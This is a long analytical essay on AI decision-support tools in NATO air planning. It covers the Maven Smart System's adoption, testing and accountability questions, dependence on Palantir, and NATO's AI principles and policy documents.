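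In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Air planning consists almost entirely of this kind of mental work, so planners who rely on decision support may lose their skills in the same way.

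Both studies tested people who were already experts. A junior planner who has only edited machine drafts may never become an expert, though no published study seems to have followed such planners. AI could also help juniors learn. Budzyń and colleagues note that exposure to AI might train clinicians. Meeuwissen thinks software could take over some of the supervision in exercises and play the enemy's aircraft, so staff could practise more often with fewer instructors. A junior who compares ten plans a day and sees in simulation why seven fail may learn more than one who spends the day copying tanker times between spreadsheets.

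A headquarters could check whether its junior staff are gaining or losing planning skill by having them plan one mission in ten by hand before they see the software's draft. If their scores on these plans fall or don't rise over a year, they need more practice without the tool.

### Commanders who see everything

Staff officers traditionally copy data into slides to brief a senior commander. Several headquarters under three- and four-star officers now brief from Maven's live display instead, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. This avoids relying on an old slide, which may still list a target that staff have since moved to the no-strike list. But the live display also shows a general much of what the officer directing the aircraft sees, which makes it tempting for the general to take over that officer's job.

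Mission command leaves such decisions to subordinates, partly because they know the details. Probasco and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software. A language model's summary may be safe for the trained intelligence officers the tool was designed for, but a senior commander who reads it may lack the background to spot a missed warning sign or an invented fact.

Centralisation also creates queues. If subordinates refer 20 decisions an hour to a general who needs an average of two minutes for each, the general is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. But requests arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so many have to wait. A standard queueing formula gives an average of six minutes from request to answer, rising to 20 minutes at 27 requests an hour.

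Nobody appears to have measured whether live displays make commanders intervene more often. The delay that let Mullah Omar escape in 2001 came from rules about authority, long before Maven existed. The same software could also shift authority to lower levels, since a small headquarters with good tools might plan what once needed a large one. Jon Lindsay cautions in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that over five decades of hopes for military AI, armed forces came to depend more on information systems and had more trouble with coordination.

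Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless decision roles and oversight change with it. A headquarters could therefore write down which decisions belong to subordinates, then record how often senior officers overrule those subordinates and how long the subordinates wait for answers.

### Who answers for what

A bad recommendation can have causes in several organisations, so each can blame another. The US Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database of potential targets, and agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence behind their entries up to date, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. In the case of Minab, Central Command created the coordinates from the agency's outdated information, according to preliminary findings reported by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore for CNN. Just Security notes that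 the command's officers reportedly did not check that information against current imagery. Palantir supplied the software and says it is not responsible for the data.

Decision support software also needs data about an air force's own units, which can be hard to get. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a target that requires four long-range cruise missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots are free, but only the squadron's files show whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile. Units often treat such records as internal administration and hesitate to share them in case others misread them or find mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider this a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

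The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not settle who is responsible for decision support tools. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

| Matter | Who could be responsible | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
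| Target record | A named officer in the agency or command that maintains it | Correct the record and pull the target from every list |
| Aircraft and crew data | The squadron | Update entries and mark old ones as expired |
| Target values and limits on risk | The air commander | Change them and record why |
| Software version | A named officer with a test team | Refuse or reverse an update |
| Attack | The commander who approves it | Show what the staff checked |

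Target values need protection from well-meant technical changes. A contractor who adjusts a weighting to make the plans look more sensible has changed the commander's priorities. An update that improves tanker planning may also accidentally alter how the program ranks targets, so the test team should run the same past cases on the old and new versions and keep the old one ready.

The commander who approves an attack is accountable for it, whatever the software recommended. But disciplining that commander would not correct an outdated record or a faulty update. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend that units appoint responsible AI officers, modelled on their safety officers, to report incidents to a central database that operators and researchers can search. They also recommend publishing some of the reports so that other armed forces can avoid the same mistakes.

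### Testing a tool before relying on it

A headquarters should test a tool on scenarios its developers have never seen, because they may have tuned it to the ones they know. The test scenarios should also cover different terrain and seasons, since Maven's vision models, trained mostly on images of deserts, did worse elsewhere.

The number of test scenarios limits how low an error rate a test can establish. If a tool makes no serious errors in n independent scenarios, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 30 error-free scenarios, the tool could still make serious errors in up to about one plan in ten. Ruling out a rate above one in a hundred takes about 300 error-free scenarios. A simulator can run that many, but experienced officers then have to judge the plans.

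Testers should next corrupt the data. They can replace some target records with versions from five years earlier, delete a fuel report or give two databases different positions for the same missile battery. The tool should detect the problem and block the affected part of the plan until someone fixes the data, because hurried commanders may ignore a warning if they can continue without addressing it. Testers also need to count false warnings, because staff who see many of them get used to dismissing warnings.

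The opposing team should be free to adapt. Over several rounds, its officers can study the tool's plans, look for patterns such as always sending the jammers in from the west, and exploit them. If the plans succeed much less often in the fifth round than in the first, the tool is too predictable.

The headquarters should then run the same scenarios with the staff alone, the staff using the tool, and the tool alone, and compare the results. The staff should be at its usual strength, with vacancies left unfilled. Half the teams should start with the tool and half without it, and the judges should not know who made which plan. Planning time should include the time an officer takes to correct and approve the plan. This comparison would also test the claim that software helps undermanned staffs by examining options they would otherwise skip.

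When a tool passes its test, the headquarters should approve it for a specific use. For example, it might let the tool plan refuelling over friendly territory when fuel reports are less than six hours old, but not propose targets in towns. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to set the time, place and context for using each tool, and to withdraw it if conditions change. They compare this with the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions. A commander can withdraw a planning tool only if the staff can plan without it, so the staff should regularly produce a plan by hand.

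### When the links fail

An enemy may cut off a headquarters' access to decision support by jamming communications or attacking the headquarters itself. In *Evolving C2 for Decisive Air Power* (JAPCC, 2025), Brigadier General Mehmet Serkan Dan, who is in charge of plans at NATO's Allied Air Command, proposes delegating some functions to dispersed centres under authorities agreed in advance. One centre might approve attacks on newly found targets in its region, and another might take over air and missile defence in its sector if the enemy disables the main operations centre. Dan would also delegate production of the air tasking order (ATO) but keep long-term planning central.

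General guidance may be enough for fighters defending their own base, but Dan acknowledges that a shared understanding of the commander's intent cannot synchronise a large composite operation. In the strike on the fuel depot, for example, the fighters might fly from one base and the jammers from another. If the headquarters delays the attack by 30 minutes and only the fighters' base receives the revised order, the jammers will arrive half an hour early and may have left by the time the fighters need them.

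Confirming each message helps, but the confirmation can also get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain they agree. The headquarters therefore needs a default, such as cancelling the mission if a base has heard nothing three hours before take-off. It can also plan smaller missions that fly from a single base. Ukraine's air force has survived partly by operating from dispersed airfields, often in small groups. Dan says large NATO operations would need new procedures and better technology to do the same.

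Installing the planning software at every base only partly solves the problem of a lost link, because each copy works from the data it had when the link failed. Two bases may assign themselves the same tanker, and both plans will still look complete. The software should show the age of each input, and the headquarters should divide scarce tankers and jammers among the bases in advance.

Permissions should also last for different lengths of time. Permission to attack a military runway might last three days, while permission to attack a building in a town might lapse after 12 hours without a new image. The authority to shoot down incoming missiles should not lapse.

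Dan warns that units acting on their own may diverge from the central plan, and wants forces to rehearse with degraded communications before a war. The centres that take over will also need enough experienced people. Meeuwissen wants trained staff who can always continue the process after a cyberattack. An air force that has used software to shrink its main headquarters may struggle to find such people for several sites at once.

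## The Maven Smart System in NATO's headquarters

In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, a decision support platform for its headquarters, from the American software company Palantir. Maven is best known for AI that finds targets, but much of what it does is combine data that staff used to gather by hand from separate systems. This helps explain both the claims about its speed and why some allies worry about depending on Palantir.

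### Joining the data, then applying AI

Gustave (2026), chief data officer at Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), describes the layers of NATO's version of the Maven Smart System in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*. SHAPE, in Belgium, runs Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts NATO's operations. The lowest layer of the system takes in data from member nations, NATO's own headquarters and forces, and open sources. Above it is an ontology, a model of the things staff deal with and the links between them. Applications such as the map and the targeting tool read from that model.

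Suppose a satellite image, an intelligence report and a target list all include the same enemy fuel depot, under different names and with slightly different coordinates. Without a common model, an officer has to notice that the three entries refer to one place. In the ontology, the depot is a single object with a position, a status and links to the brigade it supplies and the missile battery that protects it. If someone puts the depot on the no-strike list, the map and the targeting tool both update.

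None of this needs AI, although AI can help to fill the model and search it.

| Function | How the platform does it | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Bring sources together | Connects databases, sensors and reports | Data integration |
| Keep one record per object | Links entries, and matches duplicates despite typing errors | Mostly data integration, some AI |
| Find objects in images | Marks possible vehicles or launchers for an analyst to confirm | AI (computer vision) |
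| Read reports | Extracts people, places and equipment, and suggests links | AI (language models) |
| Compare units for a strike | Sets out time, distance and fuel, and ranks the candidates | Mostly calculation |
| Pass a task on | Sends a target from analyst to approver to firing unit | Workflow software |
| Control access | Checks each user's permissions against each item's markings | Data integration |

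SHAPE has installed two language models, Mistral Small from France and Llama from the American company Meta. According to Gustave, one use is to read raw intelligence reports and build the enemy's order of battle, a list of units and how they fit together, for wargames. Another is to show a commander which forces the allies can provide for a plan as their readiness changes. Software cleans the records of 32 nations, and a language model answers questions about the cleaned data. If the software merges two brigades with similar names, one of them disappears from every application that uses the data, unless an analyst checks the match.

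### From Project Maven to a NATO contract

The name "Maven" refers to both Project Maven, the 2017 Pentagon programme, and the platform that grew out of it. According to CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main company. The accuracy figures for Maven's vision models apply to only one of the platform's data sources, and NATO can connect others.

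The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well", but that by 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. In between, soldiers and developers worked in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. Soldiers told CSET that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and the developers then improved it. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give Maven a permanent place in its budget. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that an official said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems.

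NATO bought the Maven Smart System unusually fast. Its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 and announced it three weeks later in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* reports that the purchase came only six months after NATO set out its requirements, and that NATO did not disclose the price. A SHAPE representative told Janes that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, and that Maven was already in use across nine NATO nations.

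The alliance then introduced the system one headquarters at a time. In August 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which runs large headquarters exercises, began training its staff on it. Joint Warfare Centre (2025) named Palantir as the developer and called the system's use in the exercise Steadfast Duel a crucial step towards full capability. By March 2026 SHAPE and the joint command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the system, and the joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to follow in April or May. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, told Janes.

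### What "full capability" means

Press reports disagree about the system's operational status. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reported that it reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and that SHAPE announced this on 30 June. Yet on 30 November Forces News wrote that the system had achieved initial operating capability earlier in the year.

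SHAPE's statement, reprinted in Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), settles most of this. It says the system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June. Four days later, NCIA confirmed in a letter that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's security board separately cleared it for use on the alliance's classified network, in both exercises and real missions. Forces News either used the wrong term or meant an earlier stage.

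Most news reports left out the important word "technical". SHAPE does not define it, but the same statement describes wider installation in its subordinate headquarters as still to come. *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, from a Bulgarian news site, interprets the milestone as permission for the system to run on the secret network, not proof that every data feed is connected and all staff know how to use it. That reading fits SHAPE's statement. By November everyone in Allied Command Operations had access, according to Forces News, and Task Force Maven, the SHAPE team that runs the project, had counted more than 10,000 users. It did not say how many use the system regularly.

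### Does Allied Air Command use it?

Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany is NATO's permanent air headquarters. Its commander, Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, wrote in April 2026 that "we are deploying" Maven, together with a data-sharing tool called the Allied Exchange Environment. In *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, Hinds (2026) writes that they are meant to share and fuse data and automate work, so that commanders can understand the battlespace quickly. The command therefore intends to use Maven for the common picture.

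There is no public evidence that it uses Maven to write the air tasking order, match aircraft to targets or direct aircraft in flight. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gave the joint targeting system, an intelligence system and an operations log as examples of the systems whose data Maven combines. He did not mention ICC, the tool NATO's air planners were using in 2025.

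NATO is buying its next air command platform separately from Maven, through the competition between Palantir, Anduril and Athea. NCIA describes the winner's task as providing a common data foundation for air command and control, which sounds much like what Maven does for the joint headquarters. If Palantir wins, the two systems could presumably share a model of units and targets. If another company wins, NATO will have to keep two models consistent, so that a target removed from the joint list also disappears from the air plan.

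For now, Maven probably helps an air headquarters most at the start of the tasking cycle, when staff collect intelligence and screen target nominations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider the air tasking cycle significantly more complex than the army targeting for which Maven became known, so Maven's results there do not carry over to air tasking.

### Hours to minutes, and 20 people for 2,000

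Almost every report on NATO's system claims that Maven cuts decisions from hours to minutes and that 20 operators can do analytical work that once took about 2,000 specialists. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, relaying *The Times*, published both claims without attributing either figure to a named person. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command had made a stronger claim about speed in March 2026, when he wrote that AI tools could turn processes lasting hours or days into seconds. He was writing about processes in American operations, not whole decisions.

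Software could plausibly make collecting and analysing data much faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimated in an interview cited by CSIS that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. On those figures, software that collected the data instantly would cut a three-hour task to less than five and a half minutes, even if it contained no AI and nobody analysed the data any faster. But a decision also needs checking and approval, so the whole process would speed up much less. If those steps take an hour, the total would fall from four hours to about 65 minutes.

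The second claim comes from a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, and its meaning has shifted as others repeated it.

| Source | What it compares | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2024 | A cell of roughly 20 matched the performance of a 2003 cell that "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members" | One US Army corps, in exercises |
| Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026 | 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000 | The same corps |
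| 24 Канал, 2026 | 20 operators can do the analytical work of about 2,000 specialists | NATO's headquarters |

The original task was time-critical targeting, in which staff find a fleeting target and assign a unit to fire at it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the claim from outside the Army and Palantir. Its researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a development exercise in June 2023. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that CSET analysed the system with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the Pentagon. CSET considered the details of the system unsuitable for publication, and it gives no target counts, times or error rates alongside the comparison.

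The two head counts may also cover different groups, since the 2003 figure seems to include everyone who supported the cell, while the later one counts only the people in it. Maven's 20 operators also relied on analysts and on engineers from at least 21 companies. The 2003 cell worked in a real war against an enemy who was trying to hide, and satellites and networks improved over the 20 years between the two cases. Maven may well have greatly reduced the number of people needed, but a hundredfold reduction is not a safe basis for planning a headquarters' staff.

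The comparison also does not measure how good the decisions were. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. Split among 20 people, that is 50 decisions each, or 72 seconds per decision. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of speed, staffing or errors for NATO's own system.

### Dependence on one American company

NATO bought Maven during transatlantic disputes over President Trump's tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). When SHAPE announced the June 2026 milestone, it named Mistral and Meta but not Palantir. The Polish site Forsal reported that *The Times* considered the omission deliberate, because France and Germany in particular have long been sceptical about relying on Palantir for key command systems.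 NATO had already named Palantir in 2025, so it was not keeping the supplier secret, but it may have wanted to avoid an argument just before its summit in Ankara.

Both governments have also acted on their doubts at home. The Bulgarian account reports that Germany rejected Palantir for military AI and cloud services in favour of the French company ChapsVision, and that France removed Palantir's software from its domestic intelligence service. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that the German armed forces are not using Maven. France has its own alternative, Arcadia.

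24 Канал lists Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, by contrast, as supporters of NATO's system, while Forsal says only that they decided to adopt Palantir's products. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that the country signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026.

Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, told *The Times* that a visitor to SHAPE's operations centre would see Palantir on every screen. He said that in a war with Russia, NATO would use the company's system to build its operational picture and select its targets. Mosley was promoting his company's product and may have overstated Maven's role, but the role he described is exactly what worries the critics.

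Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs Task Force Maven, replied in SIGNAL Media that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system. NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. Fiona Bradley of Palantir added that NATO owns the software and that its personnel operate it. According to Seyfferth, Palantir has also said that neither the company nor the US government can switch off NATO's Maven.

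These replies address the risk of a sudden shutdown better than the problem of long-term maintenance. If the software runs on NATO's servers without needing Palantir's permission, a political dispute would not disable it overnight. But it would still need repairs, security fixes and new connections. Task Force Maven had eight people in 2026 and planned to double in size, which is still too few to maintain such a platform alone. Neither David nor Bradley explained who would do this work if Palantir stopped, or whether NATO has the source code. Without updates, the system might remain useful for months, then fall behind as enemies found weaknesses and allies changed their own equipment.

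A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how such a break could happen. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was part of the American version of Maven. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its earlier restrictions. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitted that replacing Claude on classified networks was hard because the department had relied on one vendor.

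That dispute did not remove a model from NATO's version, which uses models from Mistral and Meta. The platform can run several language models, so replacing one would be much easier than replacing the platform itself. Rozouvan reports that NATO built more than 50 applications on the platform during 2025, and all of them presumably depend on Palantir's way of representing units and targets. NATO could reduce the risk by regularly exporting the full data model in an open format and testing whether another company's software can read it.

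National alternatives have drawbacks too. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn warn in CSET's *Coalition Operations* that the search for "sovereign AI" may complicate future operations between allies. If five national platforms are each linked directly to all the others, engineers must build and maintain ten links. With a common standard, each platform needs only one translator, but all five governments have to adopt the standard and keep to it.

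### Data from 32 nations

The commander of an alliance does not automatically see the information its members hold. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official, described this problem as having three axes, according to The Strategist: five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), three levels of command and five levels of classification. That makes 75 combinations, not counting the rules of individual nations.

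A country may share an image with NATO but forbid its use for targeting, or share it with some allies and not others. Such rules are called caveats. *Coalition Operations* mentions "enormous spreadsheets" of national caveats as one source of friction in coalitions. Maven can attach these caveats to the data. In Lubecke's example, the software keeps an image marked "not for targeting" out of the targeting application. NATO has standards for writing such labels and binding them to files, and David says Maven complies with them.

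Automatic enforcement protects the country that supplied the image, but it can also hide information that the targeting staff need. Suppose this image shows a new playground beside the fuel depot. They will not see it, and nothing on their screen will show that an image is missing. An officer working outside the targeting application could see both the image and the target and warn them, if someone has that job. Otherwise the system needs a way to alert the staff that relevant information exists without revealing it, and some governments may reject even that.

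Caveats also make the "common" picture differ between users. Two officers from different countries may look at the same area and see different numbers of missile batteries because one lacks permission to view a source. The display should at least show when information has been withheld, or each officer may assume the other has made a mistake.

Releasing American intelligence to allies is slow for a similar reason. An official has to check each item against the disclosure rules for each country. CSIS describes a Maven feature that tracks these requests, uses a language model to search the rules and sends out items cleared for release. This could save days, but it cannot change the rules. *Coalition Operations* concludes that the main obstacles to such tools are political or bureaucratic, and also cites a lack of trust between partners and in the technology.

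National equipment is just as uneven. Gustave counts about 150 different air systems among the allies. Some can send their data directly to another machine, while others need a person to retype it. Lubecke says that NATO's existing programme for connecting national networks grew out of problems in Afghanistan and has progressed slowly for a decade, whereas his team adds connections within days or weeks. But a quick connection does not give the air forces a shared vocabulary, which the orchestrator had to supply in MASH.

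NATO has the advantage of faster security approval. According to CSET, approval for such software can take 18 months on American networks, but NATO's Maven received its first approval after six months and full approval after a year. That speed is useful if NATO's checks were as thorough as the American ones, but the alliance has, understandably, not published them.

### The frozen middle

David says the hardest resistance comes from his own peers, the "frozen middle" who would rather stick with PowerPoint, and not from politicians or generals. "All the admirals and generals and air marshals are all over this," he told Forces News. He called his peers' attitude understandable but dangerous, and said NATO must overcome it to win a future war.

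He knows these officers well, but he also leads the project they are slow to adopt, and he gave no survey or usage figures. Some of them may just dislike change, but others may have practical reasons. Colonels and lieutenant colonels usually run the processes that a new system disrupts, and they answer for the mistakes. During the changeover they may have to update both the old slides and the new display. An air planner whose tanker data are still in another system gains little from opening Maven.

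NATO could test which explanation is right by looking at where people stop using the system. If officers avoid it even for tasks where all the data are connected and the results are good, training and pressure from above may help. If they return to PowerPoint because a feed is missing or a unit appears twice on the map, the task force should fix those faults first. Decision support depends on officers finding and reporting such errors, and a campaign against the frozen middle could discourage them from doing so.

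## What NATO says about the place of machine recommendations

NATO's headquarters now have software that helps find targets and compare options, and officers need to know how much weight to give its recommendations. Three kinds of text apply. The law of armed conflict binds states and commanders. NATO's AI strategies are political commitments by its member governments. Papers from NATO's expert centres give the most detailed guidance, but commanders are free to ignore it. News reports tend to call all three "NATO policy", even though they differ in authority.

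### Six principles from 2021

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In the published summary, NATO commits itself and its members to six principles of responsible use, which cover all types of AI from development through deployment. The table applies them to a tool that ranks targets or proposes routes.

| Principle | What it means for the tool | What it leaves open |
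|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Staff develop and use it in line with national and international law | Allies have signed different treaties and have different national laws |
| Responsibility and accountability | A person is clearly responsible for the result | Which person, and how much care is enough |
| Explainability and traceability | Staff can understand a recommendation and trace its sources | How much explanation an officer needs |
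| Reliability | It has an explicit, well-defined use, and testers check it within that use throughout its life | The pass mark, and whether NATO or a nation certifies it |
| Governability | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch it off | Who may switch it off, and how quickly |
| Bias mitigation | Developers take steps to minimise unintended bias in the software and data | How much bias is tolerable |

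None of the principles requires a person to approve each attack. NATO calls for "appropriate" levels of judgement and "appropriate" interaction between people and machines, but does not define the word. The vagueness is probably deliberate, because thirty governments had to agree, some already had their own principles, and several operated air defences that can fire automatically. NATO describes the six principles as a baseline and says they do not supersede any existing obligation.

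The reliability principle is hard to apply to assistants built on language models. A tanker-planning tool has one well-defined use, and testers can compare its plans with known answers. A language model will answer almost any question, so a headquarters has to define the permitted uses itself, such as summarising intelligence reports, and test each one. It also has to stop officers from using the assistant for untested tasks, such as judging whether a building is a barracks.

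The 2021 summary's discussion of bias concentrates on individual traits such as gender and ethnicity, but other kinds of bias can do as much damage in an air headquarters. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that recommends how to defend bases and relies heavily on where past incidents occurred. If some bases used to report every incident and others reported few of theirs, the tool will keep recommending protection for the bases that reported every incident.

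NATO also promised in 2021 to carry out appropriate risk or impact assessments before deploying AI. It does not appear to have published one for the Maven Smart System.

### What NATO has added since

In July 2024, NATO leaders endorsed an AI strategy revised largely because of generative AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO at first released only a summary with few details. In that summary, NATO kept the six principles unchanged and called it vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

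The revised strategy adds more about testing than about the role of people. NATO wants shared testing and validation, with assessment templates, standards and the test centres of its innovation accelerator, DIANA. DIANA had 182 test centres by March 2024, but NATO does not say how many could test decision support for an air headquarters. The strategy also lists accountability in human-machine teams among the issues that merit attention, but it contains no rule for dividing responsibility between a commander who approves a faulty recommendation, the agency that supplied the data and the company that wrote the software.

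In 2025 the emphasis moved to speed. At their summit in The Hague, NATO leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which allies should bring new technological products into their armed forces within 24 months. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) says the plan helps allies accept risk, but will also create NATO standards of approval so that they can trust new products. Such standards could avoid much duplicated testing if several air forces want the same planning tool.

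The Alliance Digital Strategy followed in January 2026 and looks ahead to 2035. It calls for wide and faster use of AI "with consideration for" the six principles (NATO, 2026). This sounds weaker than the 2021 text, in which members committed to AI "in accordance with" the principles. The change may just be loose drafting, since the earlier commitment still stands.

The digital strategy is advisory for member states but becomes mandatory when they join the federated networks that NATO sets up for an operation. Countries have a practical reason to follow the requirements on data labels and technical standards, because they will have trouble exchanging data if they don't. A duty to consider principles seems harder to enforce.

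The strategy measures progress partly by how much AI and automated decision aids improve operational effectiveness. The published indicators do not include how often a tool is wrong or how often staff catch its mistakes, though NATO says more will follow in detailed plans. The strategy also calls for training to ensure trust in machine-supported operations. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, called trust "the most important thing" at a conference in Turkey, according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*. Given the evidence on automation bias, the training should also teach officers when to distrust a tool.

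NATO's overview of its innovation policy, which it updated on 30 November 2026, lists no AI strategy after the 2024 revision.

### The Review Board and its certification standard

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board writes toolkits, guides NATO's own bodies and collects good practice for member states. In its description of the board, NATO says the leaders of its AI projects will periodically assess their own work against the six principles. Self-assessment takes few resources and makes people consider the right questions, but the officers who fill in the forms usually want the project to succeed.

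The board planned a certification standard as one of its key products. Work began on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish the standard by the end of that year. The 2026 overview mentions the start of this work but not its completion, and NATO does not appear to have announced a finished standard.

The board planned a process standard, so assessors would look at how a team builds, tests and documents its tool. They might confirm that developers had tested a vision model in snow and recorded the results, without requiring the model to recognise a minimum share of tanks. The headquarters would still have to decide whether the recorded performance was good enough for the task.

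NATO's own bodies will have to comply with the standard once the board issues it, while member states may choose whether to use it. The standard would therefore apply to SHAPE's Maven, but not automatically to the version Poland is buying or to France's Arcadia.

National governments have to write most of the detailed rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes Britain's arrangements for governance, risk management, training and accountability in different uses of AI. Other allies are probably at different stages, since the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) calls the adoption of military AI across European members uneven. A composite air operation might therefore combine aircraft from a country that has tested its planning tools thoroughly with aircraft from one that has not.

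### The advice from the expert centres

The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Kalkar is one of several centres of excellence that NATO accredits but member nations fund and staff. Another, the Command and Control Centre of Excellence in Utrecht, specialises in how headquarters work. These centres are outside NATO's chain of command, and the JAPCC's handbook states that it does not represent NATO's opinions or policies.

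In the centre's 2020 essay, Pilgaard wanted the agent to recommend a plan and show the choices behind it, and the commander to decide whether to follow it. He thought the agent could make its recommendation "with certainty" because it would have found the best outcome so many times, but thousands of simulated victories justify confidence only in how the plan would perform in the simulator.

Five years later, Meeuwissen proposed that software first take over the staff's routine processes with defined limits, the sorting and calculation of large data sets, and other intermediate steps that need no human judgement. Staff would supervise the results and build them into their own work. He also sees little risk in letting AI play the enemy in exercises, because mistakes there do not affect a real operation. This order is sensible, but it is hard to say which tasks need no judgement. A tanker plan,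 for example, requires both a routine calculation of how much fuel the tanker can give away and a judgement about how much to hold back for a pilot in trouble.

In the summary of the broader March 2026 handbook, Chochtoulas and Nayyar write that AI's true power lies in "supporting, not replacing, human decision-making". According to the full text, a headquarters should introduce AI only if it can improve a clearly defined decision and if staff can verify the output against trusted sources. A fuel plan easily meets these conditions, but a prediction that the enemy will not attack tomorrow does not, because no trusted source can confirm it in time.

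Chochtoulas and colleagues recommend keeping a human in the loop for decisions with legal or ethical consequences. Supervision with a veto requires clear delegated authority and crews who have practised intervening under time pressure. They also distinguish transparency, which is access to a system's code and data, from explainability, which is a reason an officer can use. For example, if a tool flags a route as dangerous, it should identify the recent incidents nearby or the unusual traffic, so that staff can compare these with what they know. This helps an officer question the recommendation, though a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

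The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022) reviews its AI research from 2010 to 2021 and, like the handbook, carries a notice that it is not NATO's official position. In January 2026 the organisation released a study of "meaningful human control" by a group under its human factors and medicine panel, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). People use the term to mean more than having a human in the loop. For example, an officer with 20 seconds and one old image may approve an attack without meaningfully controlling it.

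The three JAPCC publications make much the same request of NATO and its governments. Pilgaard asked for a regulatory framework and standardisation agreements, and Meeuwissen for parameters, guidelines and priorities. The handbook asks governments to say which uses are acceptable, how much human control each function needs and who is responsible when a human-machine team makes a mistake. Six years after Pilgaard's essay, NATO's published strategies still contain no such list.

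### How much to hand over

The most cautious position is that software may collect, combine and display information but should not recommend what to do. None of the three JAPCC publications takes this position. The Israeli military described Lavender as software of roughly this limited kind.

A serious argument for this position starts from the way many officers describe decisions, as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Chochtoulas and colleagues warn that a focus on speed can lead people to neglect orientation, the step in which they interpret the facts through their experience, culture and values. An officer who sees a recommendation first may skip that step. But a display can also steer a decision. If a program sorts 300 buildings by a score and the officer starts at the top, the program has in effect recommended the first one. A ban on recommendations would also deprive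 a staff of good plans it had not thought of. In DASH 3, only about half the plans that people made on unfamiliar problems were valid.

Pilgaard and the handbook accept recommendations as long as a person decides. The software can then search many more combinations than a tired staff could, while the commander still sets the priorities and accepts the risk. The main worry is that the person's decision becomes a formality. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present model of oversight while targeting at machine speed. It says that, unlike a guided missile, which carries out a decision a person has already made, an AI tool "reaches the verdict itself", too fast for anyone to question. Without calling for such tools to be abandoned, the article urges allied governments to agree now which judgements should remain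 human, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. Palantir's new checks for inconsistent intelligence are a small example of that use.

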